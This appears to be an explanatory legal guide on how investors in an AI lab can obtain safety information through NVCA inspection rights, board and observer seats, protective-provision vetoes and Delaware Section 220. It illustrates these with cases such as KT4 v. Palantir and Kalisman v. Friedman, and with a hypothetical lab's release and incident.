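An investor can lose its inspection right while keeping all its shares. Under NVCA's form, the company can amend or cancel section 3.2 with the consent of investors who hold a majority of the shares belonging to Major Investors. The change can apply retroactively, and it binds investors who voted against it or never heard about it. The company must promptly notify those who did not consent, but the change stands even if the company fails to notify them.

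Suppose Major Investors hold 400 million shares in the example lab, and the five largest hold 45 million each, or 225 million together, which is more than half. If the lab asks those five to raise the Major Investor threshold from 5 million to 20 million shares, they have little reason to refuse, because they would keep their own rights. With their five signatures, the lab could end the example fund's right to inspect.

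Two terms of the form offer some protection. The first requires an affected investor's consent to a change unless the change applies to all investors "in the same fashion". But the lab would argue that a higher threshold applies to everyone, though only the smaller holders lose by it. The second term is stronger. If a provision names an investor, the company can't change it for that investor without their consent.

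The company may pause its regular reports before a public offering, but the clause allowing this covers only section 3.1, so a Major Investor may still ask for an inspection during the pause. The lab's lawyers would probably be especially cautious by then, and could still rely on the confidentiality exception.

Like the right to regular reports, the inspection right ends when the company goes public. It also ends if the company has to start reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission without a public offering. Mancero explains that this duty may apply to a company with more than $10 million in assets once a class of its shares is held by 2,000 people, or by 500 people who do not meet the commission's tests of wealth or expertise. Under optional wording, a sale of the company ends the inspection right too. If investors are paid in private shares of the buyer, the financial reports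 may continue after the sale, but inspection does not.

The investor's duty of confidentiality does not end when its information rights do. After a listing, the fund could no longer ask for the incident log, but would still have to keep any entries it had read confidential.

### KT4 Partners v. Palantir

Abramowitz's dispute with Palantir shows how quickly a company can take away the right. He first invested $100,000 through KT4 in about 2003, and estimated that its stake had grown to at least $60 million. For years he did not need formal rights. He visited Palantir at least a dozen times and usually met its chief executive, Alexander Karp. This access ended in the summer of 2015, when Karp accused him in a phone call of stealing the company's intellectual property. Abramowitz then tried to sell KT4's shares, but the sale fell through.

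On 16 August 2016, KT4 made its first formal request under the investors' rights agreement. It asked for five years of annual accounts, more recent accounts, the budget and business plan for 2017, and notices of share offerings. It also asked to inspect the company's records and to question four senior executives on 11 topics, including executives' pay and travel expenses, share sales and a possible public offering. KT4 held about 5.7 million shares, above the threshold of 5 million.

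Palantir replied on 21 August that it was reviewing the request. KT4 wrote again on 30 August. On 1 September, Palantir amended the agreement in three ways and sued Abramowitz on the same day:

- It raised the threshold to 10 million shares, so KT4 no longer qualified.
- It allowed the company to refuse a request that it and enough Major Investors considered improper or in bad faith.
- It allowed the company to withhold anything it reasonably considered "a trade secret or similar confidential information".

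The last of these exceptions is, if anything, narrower than the one in NVCA's current standard form, which doesn't require the confidential information to be "similar" to a trade secret. Investors who sign that form accept a restriction from the start that Palantir had to add during a dispute.

Palantir had the necessary consent from other investors, according to its *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2021). KT4 withdrew its contractual request and turned to Section 220, which has its own tests. The judgments therefore concern a stockholder's rights under Delaware law, and neither court decided whether the amendments broke the contract.

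In *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Slights (2018) of Delaware's Court of Chancery found enough evidence of possible wrongdoing to justify an investigation into the amendments. If Palantir had mainly wanted to protect its secrets, he reasoned, it could have refused the sensitive requests and answered the others. Instead it had led KT4 to think it was considering the request and then "pulled the rug out". He also allowed KT4 to investigate Palantir's failure to hold annual stockholder meetings and possible breaches of investors' rights over share sales.

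Slights ordered Palantir to produce audited accounts, its list of stockholders, and records on the annual meetings, the founders' share sales and the amendments. He refused access for other purposes, such as investigating Karp's pay, because KT4 had little evidence, and investigating the failed sale of KT4's shares, because that was a private grievance. The order did not include the 2017 budget or restore KT4's contractual right.

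In January 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed KT4 to inspect emails, which Slights had excluded, apparently because he expected board papers to explain the amendments. Palantir conceded on appeal that no such papers existed. The court held, in the opinion that Justia reproduces, that a company that does its formal business by email can't use that choice to keep stockholders uninformed. It also loosened a restriction on where KT4 could sue using the documents, partly because Palantir had itself sued KT4 in California.

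Palantir produced 552 documents on 1 July 2019, almost three years after the original request. It withheld another 159 as privileged and blacked out parts of 71. KT4 tried to overcome the privilege under an exception for stockholders whose interests the company's lawyers were meant to serve. By Palantir's account, the Court of Chancery refused in December 2020 because KT4 and the company were already opponents when the lawyers gave their advice. It also found that Palantir's executives had sufficiently explained the amendments under oath, by saying they wanted to keep confidential information from Abramowitz. The Delaware Supreme Court's *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* (2021) upheld the refusal. Dilworth Paxson's *Marc Abramowitz / Palantir Technologies Inc. Disputes Resolved* (2023), a two-line notice from Abramowitz's law firm, announced that the conflict had ended but gave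 no terms.

An AI lab might not behave like Palantir, and few investors are on such bad terms with a company when they first make a formal request. But the timing would be a problem even in a friendlier dispute. If the example fund asked for the objection on 20 February and the lab changed the agreement 16 days later, as Palantir did, the model would already have been on sale for about a week. The fund might also be unable to use Section 220 instead, because the standard form now includes a waiver of it.

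### When the company refuses

If the fund thinks a refusal breaks the contract, it can ask for an order requiring the lab to allow the inspection, for damages, or for both. Damages would be hard to prove, since the fund would have to show what it lost by not reading a particular file. Section 3.2 gives investors no say over releases, so winning would not by itself stop the lab from releasing the model.

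NVCA's form lets the parties choose to settle disputes in court or before a single private arbitrator. Arbitration may be cheaper and more confidential, but the loser can't appeal. If the parties can't agree on an arbitrator within 30 days of receiving a list of names, the arbitration service chooses one, but in the example only nine days separate the objection from the release. The arbitration option exempts urgent intellectual property claims, so a lab could go straight to court to protect its trade secrets while the fund's claim to see test results went to arbitration.

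The parties can also agree that the loser pays the winner's legal costs. Without such a term, each side normally pays its own, which favours a company that can afford to delay. Courts make exceptions for extreme conduct. In a January 2024 case described by the law firm Lowey Dannenberg, the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered TAG Fintech to pay a stockholder's costs because of how it had resisted a Section 220 demand. The court required "glaringly egregious" behaviour, and a lab that simply claimed its test results were confidential would fall far short of that standard.

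A fund that wants an answer before the release can probably put more pressure on the lab through the next financing round than through a lawsuit. Before deciding whether to invest again, it can ask the lab to explain in writing why it is withholding each document. A careless reply may reveal that a document exists, for example by claiming that the safety lead's memo is privileged.

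## Learning through a board seat or an observer seat

A lab can refuse a Major Investor's request for a document because it is confidential, but it can't normally refuse one of its own directors for that reason, since directors need confidential documents to do their job. An investor with a partner or employee on the board may therefore learn far more than it would through the reporting and inspection clauses. But few investors get a seat, and a director owes duties to the whole company.

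### How an investor gets a seat

An investor usually gets a board seat through the voting agreement, in which the other stockholders promise to vote for the investor's nominee. Under NVCA's sample terms, the preferred stockholders elect one director this way, the common stockholders elect two, and both groups vote together to elect the rest. One of the common seats goes to the chief executive, and the other directors can agree on an outsider for a further seat.

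To keep its seat, an investor can be required to hold either a fixed number of preferred shares or a percentage of the company. A fixed number is safer for the investor. The example fund owns exactly 1% of the lab, so if its seat depended on owning 1%, it would lose the seat as soon as the lab issued new shares to anyone else.

The lab probably wouldn't offer the fund a seat. The fund holds 2% of the preferred stock, and up to fifty investors could each hold that much. A board can't function with fifty investor directors, so the lab would give its one or two investor seats to its largest holders or to the lead investor from an earlier round. The fund also lacks the votes to elect a director alone. It could persuade other preferred holders to back a joint candidate, but it would then share that director with them.

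### What a director may read

Section 220(d) of Delaware's company law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. The company can refuse if it proves that the director mainly wants the documents for another purpose. The Section 220 waiver in NVCA's investors' rights agreement binds investors only as stockholders, so a director they choose still has this right.

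Vice Chancellor Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered". Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest stockholder, OTK Associates, which held about 13.9% of the common stock. In March 2013, OTK announced that it would nominate its own board candidates. The other directors then secretly worked on a deal to restructure the company's finances, while the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. On 29 March he received eleven documents, totalling almost 400 pages, for a board meeting the next afternoon. The other directors approved the deal without his vote.

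Kalisman sued and asked for the lawyers' advice on the deal, but Morgans withheld it as privileged. Laster ruled that directors have equal access to what the board receives, including legal advice, so a company can't share that advice with some directors and claim privilege against another. He also ruled that Morgans couldn't withhold the documents merely because it feared Kalisman would misuse them, though concrete evidence of a plan to do so might have changed the result.

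At the example lab, this would remove some of the best grounds for refusing a Major Investor. The lab normally couldn't withhold even its lawyers' advice to the board about the release from a director. It would also find it hard to argue that test transcripts are too secret for someone who must help decide whether the company is acting responsibly.

Directors still can't demand everything. Law Journal Newsletters (2016) notes that Section 220 covers only "books and records", even for a director, which is less than the parties to an ordinary lawsuit must show each other. In *Chammas v. NavLink*, a 2016 Delaware decision, a director sought internal company communications. *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, by the law firm Morris James, advises directors in light of the case to ask for what they need and not for "all communications", which might include everyday exchanges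 about ordinary business. A director looking for the objection of 20 February should therefore ask for any memo or email to the lab's executives that opposed the March release. A complaint in a researchers' chat channel may fall outside the right.

If the company refuses, the director has to sue, and even a quick case takes weeks. A court filing on Docket Alarm (2026) describes a dispute at the boat-rental company Getmyboat, where on 22 December 2025 a co-founder and director demanded records about a merger. Eight weeks later, the two sides were still arguing over whether to consolidate the resulting case with other litigation. After the same delay at the example lab, the model would already have been out for weeks.

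### How a company can shut a director out

Delaware courts recognise three ways for a company to keep legal advice from a director:

- It can make an agreement in advance. An AI lab might ask an investor's director to promise, before joining the board, not to seek advice about certain technical matters. According to Laster, the courts have not fully settled how much a director can sign away.
- The board can openly appoint a committee without the director. The committee can then hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least as far as its work requires.
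- The company can treat the director as an opponent once their interests clearly conflict and the director knows it. The director then has no reason to expect that the board's lawyers are also acting for them.

A lab would probably try to extend these exceptions to other sensitive documents, such as the test results themselves. The cases offer less support for that because they concern privilege.

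A company can also remove the director. *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (Laster, 2023) concerned a futures exchange that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offered to buy in 2021. One of the exchange's three directors, Ira Weiss, was a partner in a venture capital firm whose two funds owned about 15% of the company. Weiss wanted to hire an investment banker and look for other offers, and the other two directors began leaving him out of the discussions. On 7 December he formally demanded the documents. The next day, holders of a majority of the preferred stock removed him, and the company told him that his request was "no longer relevant". Section 220(d) protects only current directors, so he could no longer use it.

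The two funds later went to court to have their shares valued. In March 2023, thirteen months after the sale closed, Laster ordered the company to hand over privileged documents from Weiss's time on the board, because it had used none of the three recognised methods to exclude him.

An investor's board seat is better protected when the voting agreement gives that investor, by name, the right to fill it. Under NVCA's form, the stockholders promise not to remove an investor's director unless that investor asks them to or has lost its right to the seat, although optional wording also allows removal for cause. Weiss, by contrast, had been chosen by the preferred stockholders as a group, and a majority of them could remove him.

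### What the director may tell the fund

A fund learns little from a director who can't share confidential information with it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024) describes two situations in which a director may generally share such information with an investor. In the first, the investor chose the director under a contract or had enough votes to elect them. In the second, the director controls the investor or owes it a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act loyally in its interests), as a fund's manager does. Weiss met the second condition. Laster said that Weiss couldn't forget as a fund manager what he had learned as a director.

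The investor Carl Icahn's companies met neither condition at Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. They owned less than 2% of its stock and had no contractual right to a board seat. Their nominee, Teno, won election to the board. He worked for another Icahn company but did not run the companies that owned the stock, and he had agreed to a code of conduct that forbade him to pass on confidential information. When the Icahn companies used privileged material from him in a lawsuit against Illumina's directors, the Delaware Court of Chancery struck it from their complaint.

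The example fund would be in much the same position if the lab's other stockholders happened to elect one of the fund's analysts to the board. The fund would need either a contractual right to choose the director or the lab's written permission for the director to share what they learned.

Lawyers disagree about how much a director may share with the investor they represent. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that an investor is generally entitled to the same information as a director who serves as its representative. The commentary *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) finds this hard to reconcile with a 1993 Delaware decision. National Law Review's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* (2023) suggests, based on a 2020 case about a nonprofit director, that California may be stricter. Many AI labs have their headquarters in California, so a fund's dispute may not reach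 a Delaware judge.

Even where sharing is allowed, the director can't act solely in the fund's interest. Law firm Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* stresses that a director appointed by one investor still owes duties to the corporation and all its stockholders. At a public benefit corporation like the example lab, the director must also weigh the public purpose. If the director learned in February that the new model had given testers real help with a cyberattack, the fund might want to sell its shares before anyone else found out, but the director would have a duty to raise the problem with the board.

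The fund would face limits too. In *Icahn*, the Delaware Court of Chancery quotes an article that Laster co-wrote, according to which an investor that receives board information may not pass it on to outsiders, and the law treats that investor as an insider when it trades. The court left open whether a director who discovered a possible crime could ever break privilege to tell the police. A dangerous model is not necessarily evidence of a crime, so a director who warned a regulator about such a model would be taking a considerable legal risk.

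The director's reason for asking also matters. Laster cites a 2006 case in which the court found that a director had an improper purpose because he represented a stockholder that wanted to sell its shares and his pay depended on the price. Partners in venture funds usually earn a share of the profits, so a lab could try a similar argument against them. A director who asks for the test results should tie the request to the board's oversight of the release and not mention the value of the fund's shares.

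### What an observer gets

A board observer attends meetings and receives the board papers but can't vote. According to MoFo ScaleUp, companies usually grant observer rights only to certain key investors that have no director on the board. Microsoft had an observer seat at OpenAI until 2024. The example fund, with half a billion dollars invested, is more likely to negotiate an observer seat than a director's seat.

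Under the optional Section 3.3 of NVCA's investors' rights agreement, the company must invite a named investor's observer to every board meeting as long as the investor keeps a set number of preferred shares. The company must also send the observer the notices, minutes and other materials it provides to the board. The parties can add that these must arrive promptly after the directors get them, since otherwise the observer might not receive them until after the meeting.

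| | Director | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | Delaware law | Contract with the company |
| Board papers | Same as the other directors | Same as the directors, minus what the company withholds |
| Papers that never went to the board | May demand books and records | No right to them as an observer |
| Legal advice to the board | Generally included | The company may withhold it |
| Vote on a release, if the board holds one | Yes | No |
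| Fiduciary duty to the company | Yes | No |

Since observers owe the company no fiduciary duty, they can think only about the fund's interests, as long as they keep what they learn confidential. But the lack of a duty is also why companies insist on being able to exclude them. Under section 3.3, the lab may withhold papers or ask the observer to leave if their access would be reasonably likely to:

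- harm attorney-client privilege;
- disclose trade secrets or "highly confidential information"; or
- cause competitive harm or put the lab at a competitive disadvantage.

It may also exclude the observer from any part of a meeting that relates solely to a matter on which the observer or the fund may have a conflict of interest. Optional wording also allows it to exclude Competitors.

As in the management rights letter, ordinary confidentiality isn't a sufficient reason to withhold material from the observer. But "competitive disadvantage" could cover a great deal at an AI lab, including a model's release date and a list of its weaknesses. Section 3.3 doesn't require the lab to tell the observer what it has removed, so the fund might not know there was anything to dispute.

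If the fund also owned 12% of a second lab, a discussion of that rival could involve a conflict of interest. A discussion of the example lab's own safety tests probably wouldn't relate "solely" to the conflict, though the lab might still cite competitive harm.

The observer's right is harder to take away than the right to inspect, because section 3.3 names the investor, but it still ends when the company goes public. The clause also requires the representative to agree to keep board information confidential, and it doesn't state that they may report to the fund. The fund should get written permission for this, even though reporting back is presumably the purpose of the seat.

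For foreign investors, an observer seat is also one of the rights that can trigger a national security review. According to NVCA's notes, companies often use a side letter to deny them a seat for this reason.

### What reaches the board

Management normally prepares the board papers, and if they leave out safety, neither a director nor an observer will learn much about it from them. NVCA's form has an optional list of policies that the company must submit to the board for approval, with examples that include cash management, harassment, bribery and cybersecurity. None of the examples deals with model tests or safety incidents at an AI lab, though the parties can add to the list.

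Suppose the example lab's board meets on 25 February to discuss the release, and management sends the papers on 22 February. The papers would probably include a summary of the test results, because the release is a major business decision. The summary might be two pages long and conclude that the model is safe enough to sell. A director could ask how many runs had failed or which results the testers couldn't interpret, and then request the full write-up. The observer would get the summary unless the lab withheld it, but would need a director's help or the fund's inspection right to get anything more.

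The 10 April incident would come up at a later board meeting only if someone had reported it. An engineer would record it that night, a manager would have to decide it was serious enough to tell the executives, and the executives would have to decide it was serious enough to tell the board. The board would almost certainly hear about a failure that made the news, but it might not hear about a safeguard that stopped working for six hours without any customer noticing.

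Unlike a Major Investor, a majority of the board can order management to produce a quarterly count of serious incidents, with a short account of each. An observer would normally receive the count too once it was in the board papers.

The written objection is the least likely of the three to reach the directors. The safety lead wrote it two days before the papers went out, and the chief executive might regard it as an internal disagreement that a meeting had already settled. The papers might then state, accurately, that the safety team had reviewed the release. The safety lead could email the directors personally, but would be bypassing the chief executive and might not know which director would listen. A director can reduce much of this problem by asking at the meeting whether anyone has objected in writing and having the secretary record the answer in the minutes.

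Directors have a legal reason to ask such questions. Delaware law requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most serious legal risks to them. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors. The comparison with an AI lab is imperfect because Blue Bell had to comply with detailed food safety laws, but a director who never asked about model tests would still be taking a risk.

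### Safety committees and separate trusts

A lab can also set up a safety committee, as OpenAI has, and fill it with directors who have no ties to investors. The committee could read the full test results and the safety lead's memo, then tell the rest of the board only that it was satisfied with the release.

An investor's director could still ask for a committee's papers. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that the courts had not fully determined how much a committee must tell the other directors, and that the answer probably depended on the facts. The exception for committees mainly protects their dealings with their own lawyers, so the director could argue that ordinary test results remain company records no matter who has read them. An observer would have a weaker case, because section 3.3 covers board meetings and materials provided to the board but doesn't mention committees.

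Information sent to a separate trust is even harder for an investor to get. Some labs give a body outside the company the power to choose directors, as Anthropic did with its trust. If the example lab had such a trust and sent its trustees a warning about the new model, the warning would not be a board paper. A director who knew about it could demand the lab's copy, but the observer could not.

A lab may have a good reason for such an arrangement. The example fund would profit from a successful release in March and might lose money from a delay, so it isn't an impartial judge of whether the model is ready. But the arrangement would also shut out an investor that wanted to argue for caution, and that investor might first hear of the warning after the release.

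## Using veto rights over company decisions

An investor without a board seat may still hear about some decisions in advance, because the company needs the consent of its preferred stockholders to carry them out. The charter lists these decisions in its protective provisions. Investors negotiate the list to protect their money, and the standard version doesn't mention safety. But a company that needs an investor's consent has a reason to answer that investor's questions, and Delaware law requires directors to disclose important facts when they ask stockholders to vote.

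### Actions that need consent

The September 2023 edition of NVCA's model charter requires the preferred stockholders' consent for the actions below. NVCA issued an updated charter in October 2025, so an investor signing now should compare the two.

- Selling, merging or closing down the company
- Changing the charter or bylaws, which optional wording limits to changes that harm the special rights of the preferred stock
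- Issuing new shares, which optional wording limits to shares that rank equally with the existing preferred stock or ahead of it
- Changing the number of shares the company may issue
- Paying dividends or buying back shares, with exceptions such as buying shares from departing staff at no more than they paid
- Borrowing above a limit
- Creating a subsidiary that the company only partly owns
- Changing the number of directors or their votes (optional)
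- Creating or enlarging a staff share plan, or issuing blockchain tokens (both optional)

Actual charters vary. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, gives a shorter list of customary items that leaves out debt and board size.

The company needs investors' consent only to carry out an action, so its board can approve a deal before asking them. If the company goes ahead without consent, a court might not reverse the deal. In a 2010 case that NVCA's drafters cite, the Delaware Court of Chancery let promissory notes stand even though the company had issued them in breach of an investor's consent right, because money could compensate the investor. The drafters therefore offer wording that makes any act done without the required consent void from the start.

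### Approval by an investor's director

Investors can also require that certain board decisions have the support of a director they chose. Older editions of NVCA's investors' rights agreement listed these decisions in section 5.5, which covered loans and guarantees, deals with insiders, hiring and firing executives, changing the main line of business, and selling or licensing important technology. The current agreement (NVCA, 2025) has no such list.

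The 2023 charter has a simpler device, under which approval by the "Requisite Directors" can replace the stockholders' consent for debt, buybacks, staff share plans and tokens. The term means the board, and the parties can choose to require that its approval include a majority of the directors elected by the preferred stockholders.

An investor that wants a longer list should write it out in the charter. In 2015, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a requirement for a particular director's consent is invalid if it appears only in a contract or the bylaws. The 2023 charter was meant to solve this by referring to the list in the investors' rights agreement. But in a 2024 case, the same court held that a charter can't adopt the terms of a private agreement by reference, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds Charters Cannot Incorporate Private Agreements by Reference*.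 Charters are public, so writing out the list would let anyone read which decisions need the director's approval.

### Whether a safety decision needs consent

None of the four safety decisions below is on the charter's list, but a lab might need consent for a transaction connected with one of them.

| Decision | On the list? | Related action that might need consent |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | No | Giving one partner an exclusive licence to substantially all the lab's assets |
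| Dropping a safety policy | No | Changing the charter or bylaws, if they contain the policy |
| Closing a safety team | No | Moving the team into a partly owned subsidiary |
| Starting a large training run | No | Borrowing, issuing preferred shares or setting up a partly owned subsidiary to pay for it |

The veto may not protect even a policy written into the charter. If the parties chose the narrower wording on charter changes, the lab could argue that deleting a safety commitment doesn't harm the special rights of the preferred stock. Delaware law would still normally require a vote of the stockholders as a whole, but the example fund has only 1% of those votes.

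The older list of director approvals came slightly closer to covering safety decisions. The lab would have needed the investor director's support to dismiss its head of safety if that person was an executive officer, but not to dismiss other members of the safety team.

Training runs are the most likely to need investors' consent because they cost so much. Suppose the charter limits debt to $2 billion without consent, the lab already owes $1.5 billion, and it wants $3 billion of computing power for its next model. If it borrows the money to buy chips, its debt rises to $4.5 billion and it needs consent. It would also need consent if a data centre developer borrowed the $3 billion and the lab guaranteed the loan.

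The lab could avoid asking for approval by paying a cloud company month by month, since an ordinary service contract isn't borrowing. It could also lease the chips, because optional wording exempts equipment leases in the ordinary course of business. If the Requisite Directors can approve debt, the stockholders may never hear about the loan. Stockholders who do hear about it would be deciding whether the lab can afford it, and could approve it without learning anything about the model's dangers.

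### How many votes the fund needs

The company needs the consent of the "Requisite Holders". The NVCA (2025) voting agreement defines them as the holders of either "a majority" or "at least" a chosen percentage of the outstanding preferred stock, "calculated together as a single class and on an as-converted basis". At the example lab, each preferred share converts into one common share, so it counts as one share in this calculation.

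The lab has 500 million preferred shares, and consent requires the holders of more than 250 million to agree. The fund has 10 million, or 2%, so the holders of more than 240 million other shares (48% of the total) would have to join the fund in agreeing. The fund could block an action if the holders of exactly 240 million other shares also withheld consent, because only half the shares would then be left to agree. Holders who ignore the request help block the action, since the charter counts only those who agree.

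A higher threshold makes blocking easier:

| Consent required from | Shares the lab needs | Other shares the fund needs to block |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | More than 250 million | 240 million (48%) |
| At least 60% | 300 million | More than 190 million (38%) |
| At least 75% | 375 million | More than 115 million (23%) |
| At least 90% | 450 million | More than 40 million (8%) |

Founders generally want a low threshold. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, it is often just over 50%, though lead investors sometimes insist that the majority include their own vote, which gives them a veto however few shares they own. In the earlier example, the five largest investors hold 225 million shares, so the lab needs their consent plus the consent of investors holding just over 25 million more, which it could easily get without the fund.

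The fund would have more influence if its series of shares voted separately, which Chambers describes as a common alternative. In a series of 40 million shares, the fund's 10 million would be 25%, and it could block an action with the support of holders of only 10 million more.

An investor could also ask for a personal veto in a contract. The Delaware Court of Chancery cast doubt on such vetoes in February 2024, when it struck down an agreement that required the board of the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's consent before various decisions. Delaware's legislature responded by adding section 122(18) to the state's company law. According to Morgan Lewis, companies may now make these agreements if they get something in return and the same terms would be lawful in a charter.

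In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the stockholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the vetoes themselves were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). A fund with a new contract would rely on section 122(18), but the directors would still owe their usual duties when signing the contract and carrying it out.

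### Asking questions before giving consent

The veto over new shares is probably the most useful one at a lab that raises money often. Suppose the example lab asks its preferred stockholders on 23 February to approve a new series that would be paid ahead of theirs. The fund could reply that it will decide once it has seen the test results for the March model and knows whether any staff have objected to the release.

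The protective provisions don't oblige the lab to answer, and whether it does will depend on how much it needs the fund's consent. If holders of 245 million shares have already agreed, the fund's 10 million would complete the majority, and a lab in a hurry might well show the fund a summary. The lab can ignore the letter if holders of 300 million shares have already agreed.

The lab may not ask for the fund's consent. Delaware law generally lets stockholders act by written consent without a meeting, so the lab can collect signatures from its largest investors and notify the others afterwards. The fund should therefore talk to other preferred stockholders before they sign. The fund can't freely share confidential information it already has, but it can suggest questions for them to ask.

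Investors can also get information through a sale of the company. An optional clause in NVCA's investors' rights agreement requires the company to share draft deal documents with a lawyer for the investors, and with that lawyer's clients, from the time it starts considering a sale. The drafts might include a list of known legal or technical problems, because buyers usually ask for one. But many voting agreements have a "drag-along" clause, which obliges the other stockholders to support a sale once the required holders approve it. The fund might therefore have to vote for the sale even after reading about the April incident in a draft.

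### What directors must disclose before a vote

When directors of a Delaware company ask stockholders to act, they must fully and fairly disclose all material information within the board's control. The Delaware Supreme Court stated this duty in *Stroud v. Grace* (1992). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable stockholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The duty also applies to private companies and probably covers a request for consent under the protective provisions.

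Stockholders do win such cases. In *Mindbody*, which concerned the sale of a software company, the Delaware Supreme Court in 2024 upheld a finding that the company's chief executive had failed to tell stockholders important facts about his dealings with the buyer before they voted (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026).

The duty has several limits:

- It depends on a request for stockholder action. If the lab releases a model without asking for a vote, its directors mustn't knowingly mislead stockholders, but they needn't volunteer the test results.
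- It covers facts, and a fair summary usually satisfies it. The fund couldn't use it to demand transcripts or the full incident log.
- A fact that would merely be helpful isn't material, and directors don't have to accuse themselves of wrongdoing.
- Under NVCA's 2023 charter, directors don't pay damages for honest carelessness. Unless the fund can show disloyalty or bad faith, it would do better to ask a court to delay the vote until the directors correct the omission.

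If the directors choose to discuss a subject, they must not mislead stockholders by leaving out important facts. A lab that tells stockholders its new model passed its safety tests would also have to mention an important test the model failed. The fund can use this rule by asking about safety before the vote, since even a brief reassurance may oblige the directors to say more.

### Whether a safety failure would be material

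Suppose that in May the example lab agrees to merge with a larger company and asks its stockholders to approve the deal. If fixing the April incident will cost $20 million, or 0.04% of the lab's value, it is probably not material on financial grounds. But the directors would almost certainly have to disclose the incident if customers who provide a fifth of the lab's revenue are threatening to leave because of it. They would also find it hard to leave out the incident if the buyer had lowered its price after reading about it.

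When a lab asks existing investors to approve a new class of shares, they need to judge why it wants the money and whether the new investors' terms are fair. An incident would be material if the lab was raising the money largely to pay claims over it. If the new investors had demanded special protection against those claims, the lab could hardly argue that the incident was unimportant to the existing investors. The incident would be much less relevant to a small increase in the number of authorised shares for staff.

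The written objection is less likely to be material on its own, because companies often overrule staff, but the facts in it may still be material. If the safety lead had written that the model could help an untrained person attack a power grid, stockholders would want to know about that ability more than about the disagreement. But if the memo never reached the directors, they might disclose neither.

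### Should investors have a veto over safety decisions?

An investor could ask for a new protective provision that covers model releases or safety policies. The main objection is that investors may use a veto to make more money. NVCA's drafters point out that stockholders, unlike directors, can generally vote in their own economic interest. Suppose the lab's board wanted to delay the March release by three months, which would reduce profit by $1 billion. The fund's share of that loss would be about $10 million, and it would have no duty to weigh the money against harm to the public. Investors could block the delay if they had a veto over changes to the release date.

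A veto could also slow decisions down. If a lab discovers that a model is helping criminals, it shouldn't have to collect consents from holders of 250 million shares before withdrawing it. And an investor with a stake in a rival might want to delay a safe release.

Supporters can reply that the charter could require investors' consent to weaken a safety policy but let the board strengthen the policy, delay a release or withdraw a model on its own. Boards face commercial pressure too, and some investors would lose heavily from a disaster because they own shares across the economy. A veto would also give investors notice of a change while they could still oppose it.

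This answers the worry about blocked delays, but investors could still approve a weaker policy in exchange for cheaper shares in the next round. Requiring approval from a director appointed by an investor would reduce that risk, because the director has duties to the whole company. An investor that mainly wants to know what the lab is doing has a better case for advance notice, which leaves the lab in control of its releases.

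## Demanding books and records under Delaware law

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any stockholder of a Delaware corporation inspect some of its books and records for a proper purpose. It sets no minimum shareholding, so the example fund could use it even if it held too few shares to be a Major Investor. But the fund may have given up the right when it invested.

### The waiver in the standard contract

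Under section 3.7 of NVCA's investors' rights agreement, each investor waives its Section 220 rights until the company goes public. The waiver covers the stockholder list, the records of subsidiaries, and "similar rights under other applicable law". The investor confirms that it has reviewed the waiver with its lawyers and agrees to it knowingly and voluntarily.

The drafters reason that Major Investors already receive reports and may inspect records, while smaller investors can ask for the company's share counts. But giving up Section 220 rights and getting only share counts is a poor exchange for a smaller investor that wants safety records. The fund would be in that position if the example lab set its Major Investor threshold at 20 million shares.

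NVCA added the waiver in 2020, according to the legal magazine Delaware Lawyer (2022). The law review article *Stealth Governance* (2022) describes waivers of inspection rights as apparently common, but the law firm Stradley Ronon writes in *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* that it doesn't typically see investors agree to NVCA's version. The October 2025 form prints the waiver without the square brackets that mark optional wording, so an investor that wants to keep its inspection rights has to ask the company to delete the clause.

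A note in the form warns that a waiver has no effect if the company puts it only in its charter or bylaws. Delaware courts have rejected such limits since the 1920s. David (2024), in *Peneff Holdings LLC v. Nurture Life, Inc*, cites a 1968 case in which the court voided a charter term that reserved inspection for holders of 25% of the shares. The company therefore needs a contract with each stockholder, and some may never have signed one:

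- Employees don't usually sign the investors' rights agreement. However, *Bargaining Inequality* (2021) reports that large startups now regularly put a waiver in their stock option agreements. Delaware Lawyer considers it unclear whether employees can give up a stockholder's right before they own any stock.
- Someone who buys common shares from a former employee may not sign the investors' rights agreement either, though the company may demand a waiver before it approves the sale. A buyer of preferred shares who wants the seller's contractual rights has to accept the whole agreement, including the waiver.
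- Investors who signed before 2020 may have an agreement without a waiver. If other investors later vote for a new version that contains one, it is uncertain whether it binds those who didn't agree. David mentioned this question in *Peneff* but didn't have to answer it.

### When courts enforce a waiver

A waiver of Section 220 rights has to be clear. Peneff Holdings had invested about $4 million in Nurture Life, which sells prepared meals for young children. After an affiliate of Peneff took Nurture Life to arbitration and to court, the company amended its investors' rights agreement so that anyone who took legal action against it would no longer be a Major Investor. Nurture Life then argued that Peneff had lost its Section 220 rights too. David rejected this because the agreement gave Major Investors a contractual right to inspect but didn't waive the statutory right of other stockholders.

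David was then a magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a judicial officer who ranks below the court's judges. Magistrates decide many Section 220 cases, and either side can ask a judge to review the magistrate's report.

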